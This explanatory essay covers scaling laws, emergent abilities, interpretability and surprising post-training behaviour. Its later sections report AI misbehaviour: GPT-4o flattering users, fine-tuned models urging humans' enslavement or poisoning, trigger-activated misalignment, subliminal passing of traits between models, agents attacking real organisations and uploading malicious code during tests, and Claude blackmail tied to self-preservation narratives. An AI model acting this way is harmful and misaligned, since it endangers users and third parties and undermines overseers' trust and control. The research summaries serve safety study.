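The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal model would still have with unlimited data. It is above zero because text is only partly predictable. For example, even an ideal model can't reliably predict which name comes after "my sister is called". The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

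*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values, a tenfold increase in N cuts the second term to 45% of what it was, however large the model already is. This constant ratio makes the term a power law. A tenfold increase in D cuts the third term to 43%.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a company can spend the same computation on a large model with little data or a small model with a lot. DeepMind did both, with models called Gopher and Chinchilla:

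| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

Gopher loses more from its shortage of data than it gains from its size.

### An expensive mistake

Gopher had these proportions because of earlier advice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found that the loss followed power laws in model size, data and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered; changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

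They also used their curves to work out how best to use more computation. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Other builders followed this approach, and most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

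Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the computation should be used to train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much data. Their results imply a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Builders usually lower it during a run, on a schedule that should match the run's length. Kaplan's group used the same schedule length for all its models. The loss partway through a long run is higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, so the group's measurements made shorter training look worse than it was. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) credits Porian and others with finding further causes, such as whether to count the parameters in the word embeddings. These choices mainly distort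 the results for small models, and Kaplan's models were mostly small.

DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every kind of task, and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because DeepMind had also changed the optimizer and a few other details. According to the formula, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with roughly half the computation. It would also have been about a sixth of Gopher's size, and so much cheaper to run.

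Hoffmann's group also made a mistake. It estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants published for the third, a fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colors of points on a published chart. They found constants that fit better and gave a ratio of about 20. The original fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop before it reached the best constants. The reported margin of error was also so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

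Few builders now aim for 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a smaller model trained on far more tokens is cheaper to run.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best public evidence that builders can forecast a large model's performance is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula L = aC^b + c to the results of small models, where L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and c is the loss that remains with unlimited computation. The small models were trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most about a ten-thousandth of the computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted its final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

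OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from models trained with up to a thousandth of the computation. It fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the pass rate. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The negative logarithm of 1% is 4.6. If every tenfold increase in computation halves that number, the pass rate will rise to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. Someone who knows the steady trend in the logarithm can therefore predict the steep rise in the pass rate.

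Researchers can use small models to predict a larger model's success rate on a problem only if the small models solve it often enough to measure their own rate. To forecast GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval coding problems, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

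Some abilities didn't follow any such trend. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models had become less accurate at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

### Forecasting from very small models

More recent work has tried to make such forecasts with less compute. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters. With 4 random combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one, but it predicted larger models poorly. With 256, its predictions were accurate.

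Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This helps explain why many researchers had concluded that scaling laws don't hold for small models. A thorough search is practical at 4 million parameters, because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at that size, if the data grow in proportion. Researchers can then use the transfer methods described earlier to carry the best settings over to a larger model.

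### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Builders can't tell from a forecast of the loss what a model will be able to do. According to the formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.03, yet their MMLU scores differ by 7.6 points. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvements in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities it called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so nobody could predict them by extending the smaller models' scores. On a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

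Word in Context is another example of how performance that stays flat as models grow can mislead people. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50%. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given only one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed a different design. PaLM, which kept the same basic design but was about three times larger, clearly beat chance.

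In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. In a hypothetical example, four models of increasing size add numbers with five-digit answers, and each digit is right or wrong independently of the others.

| Model | Chance that a digit is right | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong digits |
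|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by exactly one from each model to the next. But the first model would probably get no answers entirely right on a test of 100 questions, and anyone who counts only entirely right answers will see an ability emerge.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way, because a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a question has two options, and four successive models give the right one probabilities of 44%, 48%, 52% and 56%. Their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. A measure that uses the probability itself, such as its squared distance from 100%, changes gradually, from 0.31 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19.

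Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. The sudden improvement became gradual when they counted wrong digits. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

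Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on tests without partial credit. The multiple-choice example above answers that objection. Still, Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists replied that the argument didn't fully dispel the notion of emergence.

The metric argument is strong evidence that nothing in the model has to change abruptly. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so users do get a sudden improvement. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if someone can find it before the jump. Someone who knew the per-digit figures for the first three models could have guessed 90% per digit for the fourth, and so predicted its score of 59%. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast worked much like that. But the right measure is easier to choose after the jump. For six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found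 that the loss was already improving while the scores were flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

### From loss to test scores

Builders can predict a test score from the computation if the loss changes smoothly with computation and the score changes smoothly with the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often the second condition holds. It reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks by Gadre and others and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much for a usable forecast, or showed no trend.

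Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their losses on a common text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching the common text from web pages to computer code changed which of two training datasets seemed to make models improve faster. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices.

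The 39% comes from one collection of fairly small models, so it doesn't measure how often forecasts fail at leading companies. Lourie, Hu and Cho also acknowledge that better methods might fix some of the problems, as they did for training, which used to be notoriously difficult.

The loss depends on the probability of the right answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. If the right answer's probability rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer's rises from 5% to 25%, the loss improves but the model starts getting the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, and suggests forecasting the wrong answers' probabilities too.

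More encouragingly, models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. Lourie and colleagues, who credit this finding to Mayilvahanan and others, confirmed it on several simple tests in a 2026 paper. A builder can therefore compare two designs by their losses alone, without knowing which abilities a given loss will bring. But the result no longer holds if the data change, and builders often change the data. The loss formula also leaves out the effects of post-training, and it is even less useful for predicting what a model tends to do than what it can do.

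### Why would the loss follow a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws. They hoped for a theory that would explain these laws the way the physics of molecules explains the behavior of gases. Researchers have since proposed several explanations.

One proposed explanation for scaling laws starts from the structure of the data. Suppose a model stores reference points and answers each question from the nearest one. Ten times as many points make the gaps between them ten times smaller if the questions lie along a line, but only 1.26 times smaller if the questions vary in ten independent ways. The error then follows a power law, and it falls more slowly when the data can vary in more ways. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some simpler statistical methods behave like this, with an exponent of very roughly 1 divided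 by the number of relevant features.

Eric Michaud and others have suggested that scaling laws arise because predicting text takes many separate skills, and a model learns the most common ones first. If the kth skill is needed 1/k² as often as the first, the hundredth is needed 10,000 times less often. The loss due to unlearned skills then falls as a power law, from about 0.1 after ten skills to 0.01 after a hundred. This account is attractive because it allows each skill to arrive suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly.

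A third idea relies on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. In a network of width m, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. If interference caused most of the avoidable loss, that loss would be proportional to 1/m. The number of parameters, N, grows with the cube of the width if depth grows in proportion to width, so the exponent for N should be about 1/3. That is close to the fitted value of 0.3478, but this is only one matching number, and the argument doesn't explain the exponent for data.

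These explanations could all be partly right, which makes them hard to test against each other. The first two contain quantities that are hard to measure in real text, such as how many ways it varies or how often predicting it requires each skill, so a theorist can choose values that produce the known exponent. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as regularities that people found in data. Theorists can derive power laws for simplified networks, but no theory yet predicts the exponents across realistic ones, and Simon's group lists this as an open problem.

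### How far to trust the curve

Without a theory, the form of the curve is itself a guess, and small experiments may not be able to test it. Here are two formulas for the loss, with C as the computation in arbitrary units:

| C | 4/C^0.1 | 1 + 3/C^0.147 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 3.14 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

A builder with results up to 100 units would struggle to choose between the two formulas, since they differ by at most about 1% over that range. At a million units they differ by more than a third. The first formula also predicts that loss will approach zero, which is impossible for text. Kaplan's formulas had the same defect.

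Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem in 2026 when they compared transformers that normalize before each sub-layer with transformers that normalize after it. Normalizing before was better at every size they tested. When they let each design have its own minimum loss, the extended curves crossed, predicting that normalizing after would be better for large enough models. When they assumed a shared minimum, the curves predicted that normalizing before would remain better. They recommended normalizing before because it was easier to tune and did better at sizes close to those tested, where they trusted the curves most.

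Sometimes researchers can tell from the scaling curves alone that they must fail. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their law for computation would eventually predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. The two crossed at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to break down by then. This was more warning than the ideal gas law gives of its failure at high pressure, but they could only guess what would happen at the crossing point.

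Extending a curve is justified mainly because the builder keeps the training method the same. OpenAI designed GPT-4's training methods to behave predictably at different sizes, so its success in extending the curve was partly a result of engineering. Differences in method, such as the learning-rate schedule and how parameters were counted, led Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups to recommend very different model sizes. Nguyen argues that regularities in deep learning generally hold only within closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which applies both to objects falling to the ground and to the Moon's orbit.

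If the training method stays the same, a good record is a reasonable basis for forecasting the loss, and training a few models of intermediate size improves the forecast. Hoffmann's group had only two comparable large runs, and saw signs that the best model size was growing more slowly than its power law implied. The group also never repeated text within a training run, so a builder who runs out of new text and starts repeating the old can't work out the effect from the group's formula and has to run new experiments.

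## Behavior that appeared after training and surprised the builders

How a model treats people depends heavily on post-training, which the scaling formulas leave out. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the post-training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the new version within days.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed this behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, called that post "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good postmortem after a service outage.

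According to the second account, several reward signals score the model's replies during reinforcement learning for things like correctness, helpfulness and safety. The builders choose how much weight each signal gets. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

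Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. As an invented example, suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives approval a fifth of the total weight, the candid reply still scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size would also be harmless alone, but the two together give approval two-fifths of the weight, and the flattering reply then scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

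The combined model's results on OpenAI's math, coding, chat and personality tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to get users' approval would do well. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process didn't include a test for it.

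The only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new model before release. Some said this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

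OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". It didn't report an ablation, such as retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Still, the explanation is plausible, and OpenAI could have worked it out beforehand, since people tend to like agreeable replies. The failure therefore had more to do with a missing test than with anything mysterious about neural networks.

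### Bad code and harmful advice

Hardly anyone could have predicted the next case. Jan Betley and Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI, with researchers from several other institutions, wanted to know whether models can describe their own tendencies. A model they had trained on examples of risky bets described itself as "bold". Next they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that hackers could exploit. Nothing in the data labeled the code as insecure.

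Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers noticed that a model trained on insecure code had changed in other ways too. Asked to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, the model gave a reasonable score of 15, but it also rated its own alignment at only 40. Computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. Then the team tried harmless questions. The model answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

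The team named this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several variations on the experiment:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects |
|---|---|
| 6,000 insecure answers | Frequent |
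| The same requests with secure answers | None |
| Insecure answers to users who wanted them for teaching | None |
| Only 500 different insecure answers | Few |
| Insecure answers only when a trigger phrase is present | Only with the trigger |

The teaching version is the most informative because it used the same code and changed only the users' requests, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. The misaligned model also hadn't simply lost its training to refuse, since it turned down harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken model (one fine-tuned to stop refusing). Yet it volunteered more harmful answers to innocent questions.

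Almost any odd result can seem obvious in hindsight, so before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed it only when the team asked for answers in code. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, and the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), said it was still unclear how the behavior spreads between tasks.

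### A villain that the model already knew

By then OpenAI had found a large part of the answer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by showing that the effect had little to do with code. Training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects caused it too, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so it can't depend on undoing that training.

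Reinforcement learning could also produce the behavior. In those experiments, the model received only a score for each answer, and wrong answers scored higher. A score contains far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something already present in the model.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that splits the activity into millions of features. One feature, normally most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

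Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. As a crude illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a model writes as a helpful expert 99% of the time and as a villain 1% of the time. The expert writes insecure code in 5% of cases and the villain in 90%, so each insecure example multiplies the odds of the villain by 18. Two examples would raise the villain's share to 77%. This would also explain the teaching result, because when a teacher asks for insecure code, the expert supplies it as readily as the villain does, and the odds don't change.

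Gradient descent isn't this tidy, and GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time after training on 6,000 examples. Wang and colleagues also found other relevant features, several of them related to sarcasm. They wrote that they have a limited understanding of how the features produce particular behaviors.

Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code cut the harmful answers to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead cut them to 0.5%, though that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of bad behavior hadn't fully returned to normal after longer retraining.

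### What the 2026 studies added

Researchers have since found more evidence for the persona explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web pages for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant internal structure before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it a more plausible cause than structure found only in the misaligned model.

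*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another possible explanation, that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. To distinguish between the two explanations, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep playing its other characters as before. If the assistant still turned harmful, this damage couldn't be necessary for the change.

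The training data also may not have to be harmful to produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in this field, describes models trained on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned. After training on scatological preferences, 4.5% were. Another group had measured 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code, so a rate of a few percent is poor evidence that a model has learned to be malicious.

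Many results are too large to dismiss this way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. But these rates depend on the questions, the grader and the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways.

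Knowing about personas hasn't led to a reliable way to prevent misalignment either. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers changed the pretraining data to make models better behaved from the start. All four of their models still became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on those lists. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named its teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through the numbers, even after the researchers had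 removed those with negative associations. The effect mostly required the teacher and student to be the same model.

This surprise came with a theorem, which a model with two parameters can illustrate. Suppose a teacher and a student both compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and start with w₁ and w₂ at zero. Learning some trait moves the teacher to (3, 1). The student is then trained to copy the teacher's output on an irrelevant input, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the teacher gives 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and squared error as the loss, one step takes the student to (0.4, −0.4). The second parameter has moved away from the teacher's value, but the student is closer to the teacher overall, with the squared distance down from 10 to 8.72. Whatever the input, a small enough step of this kind never moves the student farther from the teacher.

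The theorem assumes a single step of gradient descent, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network that recognizes digits. The student copied only three spare outputs of its teacher, on images of pure noise, and still learned to recognize 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each step that also improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

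Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a language model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers to its internal activity, and that a student model trained on its output learns a similar list. This let them predict which preferences would pass to the student. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the list didn't change the original model's preferences, and the student didn't pick up a preference for those animals.

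Blank's group also found that Adam transfers preferences between language models but plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, does not. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights alone. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The digit network shows that the effect isn't always an artifact of LoRA, but no one could have predicted from the theorem alone when to expect it in a language model.

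### Attacks during testing

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued what AISI calls a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software the victim relies on.

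The investigators could explain part of this. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. The tasks were misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models toward more extreme methods. The testers had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told explicitly not to deceive people. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying the agents' activity went to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The setup explains why the models were under pressure and able to attack, but not why they attacked instead of giving up.

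Anthropic had similar incidents in its own evaluations. It had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

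A mistaken belief that nothing they did was real can't fully explain why the models attacked. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Steadier inputs similarly turned out not to explain batch normalization. Anthropic adds that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, never hid what they were doing and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use.

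### Are such failures rare, humanlike and quickly fixed?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think people read too much into cases like these. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited incidents including the ChatGPT update that flattered users as evidence that AIs develop alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that the behavior is recognizably human and rare, and that developers make models safer by releasing them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

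The persona research mostly supports them on the first point, since the harmful characters came from human writing. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic likewise traced blackmail by Claude to internet text about evil, self-preserving AIs, and says newer models no longer do it. But a humanlike failure can still be hard to predict. The safety researchers in Betley's survey knew that the internet is full of writing about villains, and the results still surprised them. Subliminal learning isn't humanlike at all, since people don't come to love owls by reading lists of numbers.

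Most conversations with chatbots go fine, and emergent misalignment has mainly appeared in models that researchers trained badly on purpose. But the flattery was a general tendency of an updated model in a product with 500 million weekly users. At that scale, even a fault that affected one user in a million each week would affect 500 people.

The best argument for building models without fully understanding them is that problems can be fixed quickly. OpenAI began restoring the old model four days after it started rolling out a flattering one, and Wang's group needed only about 120 examples to remove nearly all the misalignment from a model it had trained on insecure code. Neither fix required a full explanation of the problem, but somebody had to notice it first. Flattery is easy to spot, whereas Betley's team found emergent misalignment only because a model gave itself a low score and the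 team kept asking questions. In some of Wang's experiments, the toxic persona feature was already more active in models that had passed the misalignment test.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehavior was, they had questions that reliably brought it out, and an automatic grader could recognize it. A company checking a new model for a fault that nobody has thought of has none of these advantages.

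## Reading the mechanisms inside a trained model

If researchers could use a model's internal numbers to work out what it computes, they might find faults that nobody had thought to test for. They have come closest to doing this with a very small network that does one kind of sum.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with a little over 200,000 parameters to do addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

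Nanda analyzed the trained parameters and found that the network uses trigonometry. It treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

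cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 270° and 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer C with a third identity:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

On the clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbor 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

With 113 positions on the circle, the right answer's neighbors would score 0.998, which is dangerously close to 1. The network avoids this by using five circles at once. On one of them, going up by one number means moving 14/113 of the way around. On the others the step is 35, 41, 42 or 52 hundred-and-thirteenths. If all five count equally, the scores are:

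| Step on the circle | Right answer | Wrong by 1 | Wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/113 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35/113 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41/113 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42/113 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52/113 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The 14/113 circle can barely distinguish the right answer from one that is wrong by 8, but the 35/113 circle easily can.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed wave patterns throughout the network. These showed that it could be working this way, so the team changed the network to test whether it was. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five waves from the output scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five. The original loss was only about 0.0000002, so this improvement had no practical value, but it shows that the parts they removed weren't helping. Deleting the ten patterns of activity that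 carry the five cosines and five sines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Few results in deep learning come this close to complete mechanistic understanding, though about 15% of the neurons didn't fit the formula well.

Knowing the mechanism also let the team study what led to the sudden improvement. Throughout training, they measured the network's performance with only the five waves and with those waves removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's loss on new pairs hardly changed, but the trigonometric method was gradually forming inside it. The jump came afterward, while weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters, removed the memorized answers. But the team could take these measurements only after working out the finished mechanism, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

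Later researchers have built on this. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a network that generates images. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes transformers redesigned to favor the circle so that they generalize sooner. But training doesn't always produce this method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention layers can learn modular addition without using the identities.

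### Finding features in a language model

A language model is much harder to analyze, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features overlap. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something, such as a word, a mood or the state of Texas. Superposition may also help explain scaling laws.

Two neurons can represent three features. Let feature A be the activity (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions spaced evenly around a circle. We can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each of its two numbers by the activity of the corresponding neuron, adding the results, and counting anything negative as zero. If only B is present, this gives 1 for B and 0 for the others. If A and B are both present, each gets 0.5 and C still gets 0. If all three are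 present, they cancel out and each gets 0. So the scheme works as long as few features are present at once. But we can't tell B from C by looking only at the first neuron, because its activity is −0.5 for both.

In a real model, researchers don't know the patterns in advance, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It rewrites each snapshot of the model's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list, and training adjusts the list until the sums come close to the original snapshots. OpenAI found its toxic persona feature with a sparse autoencoder. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more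 concepts. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

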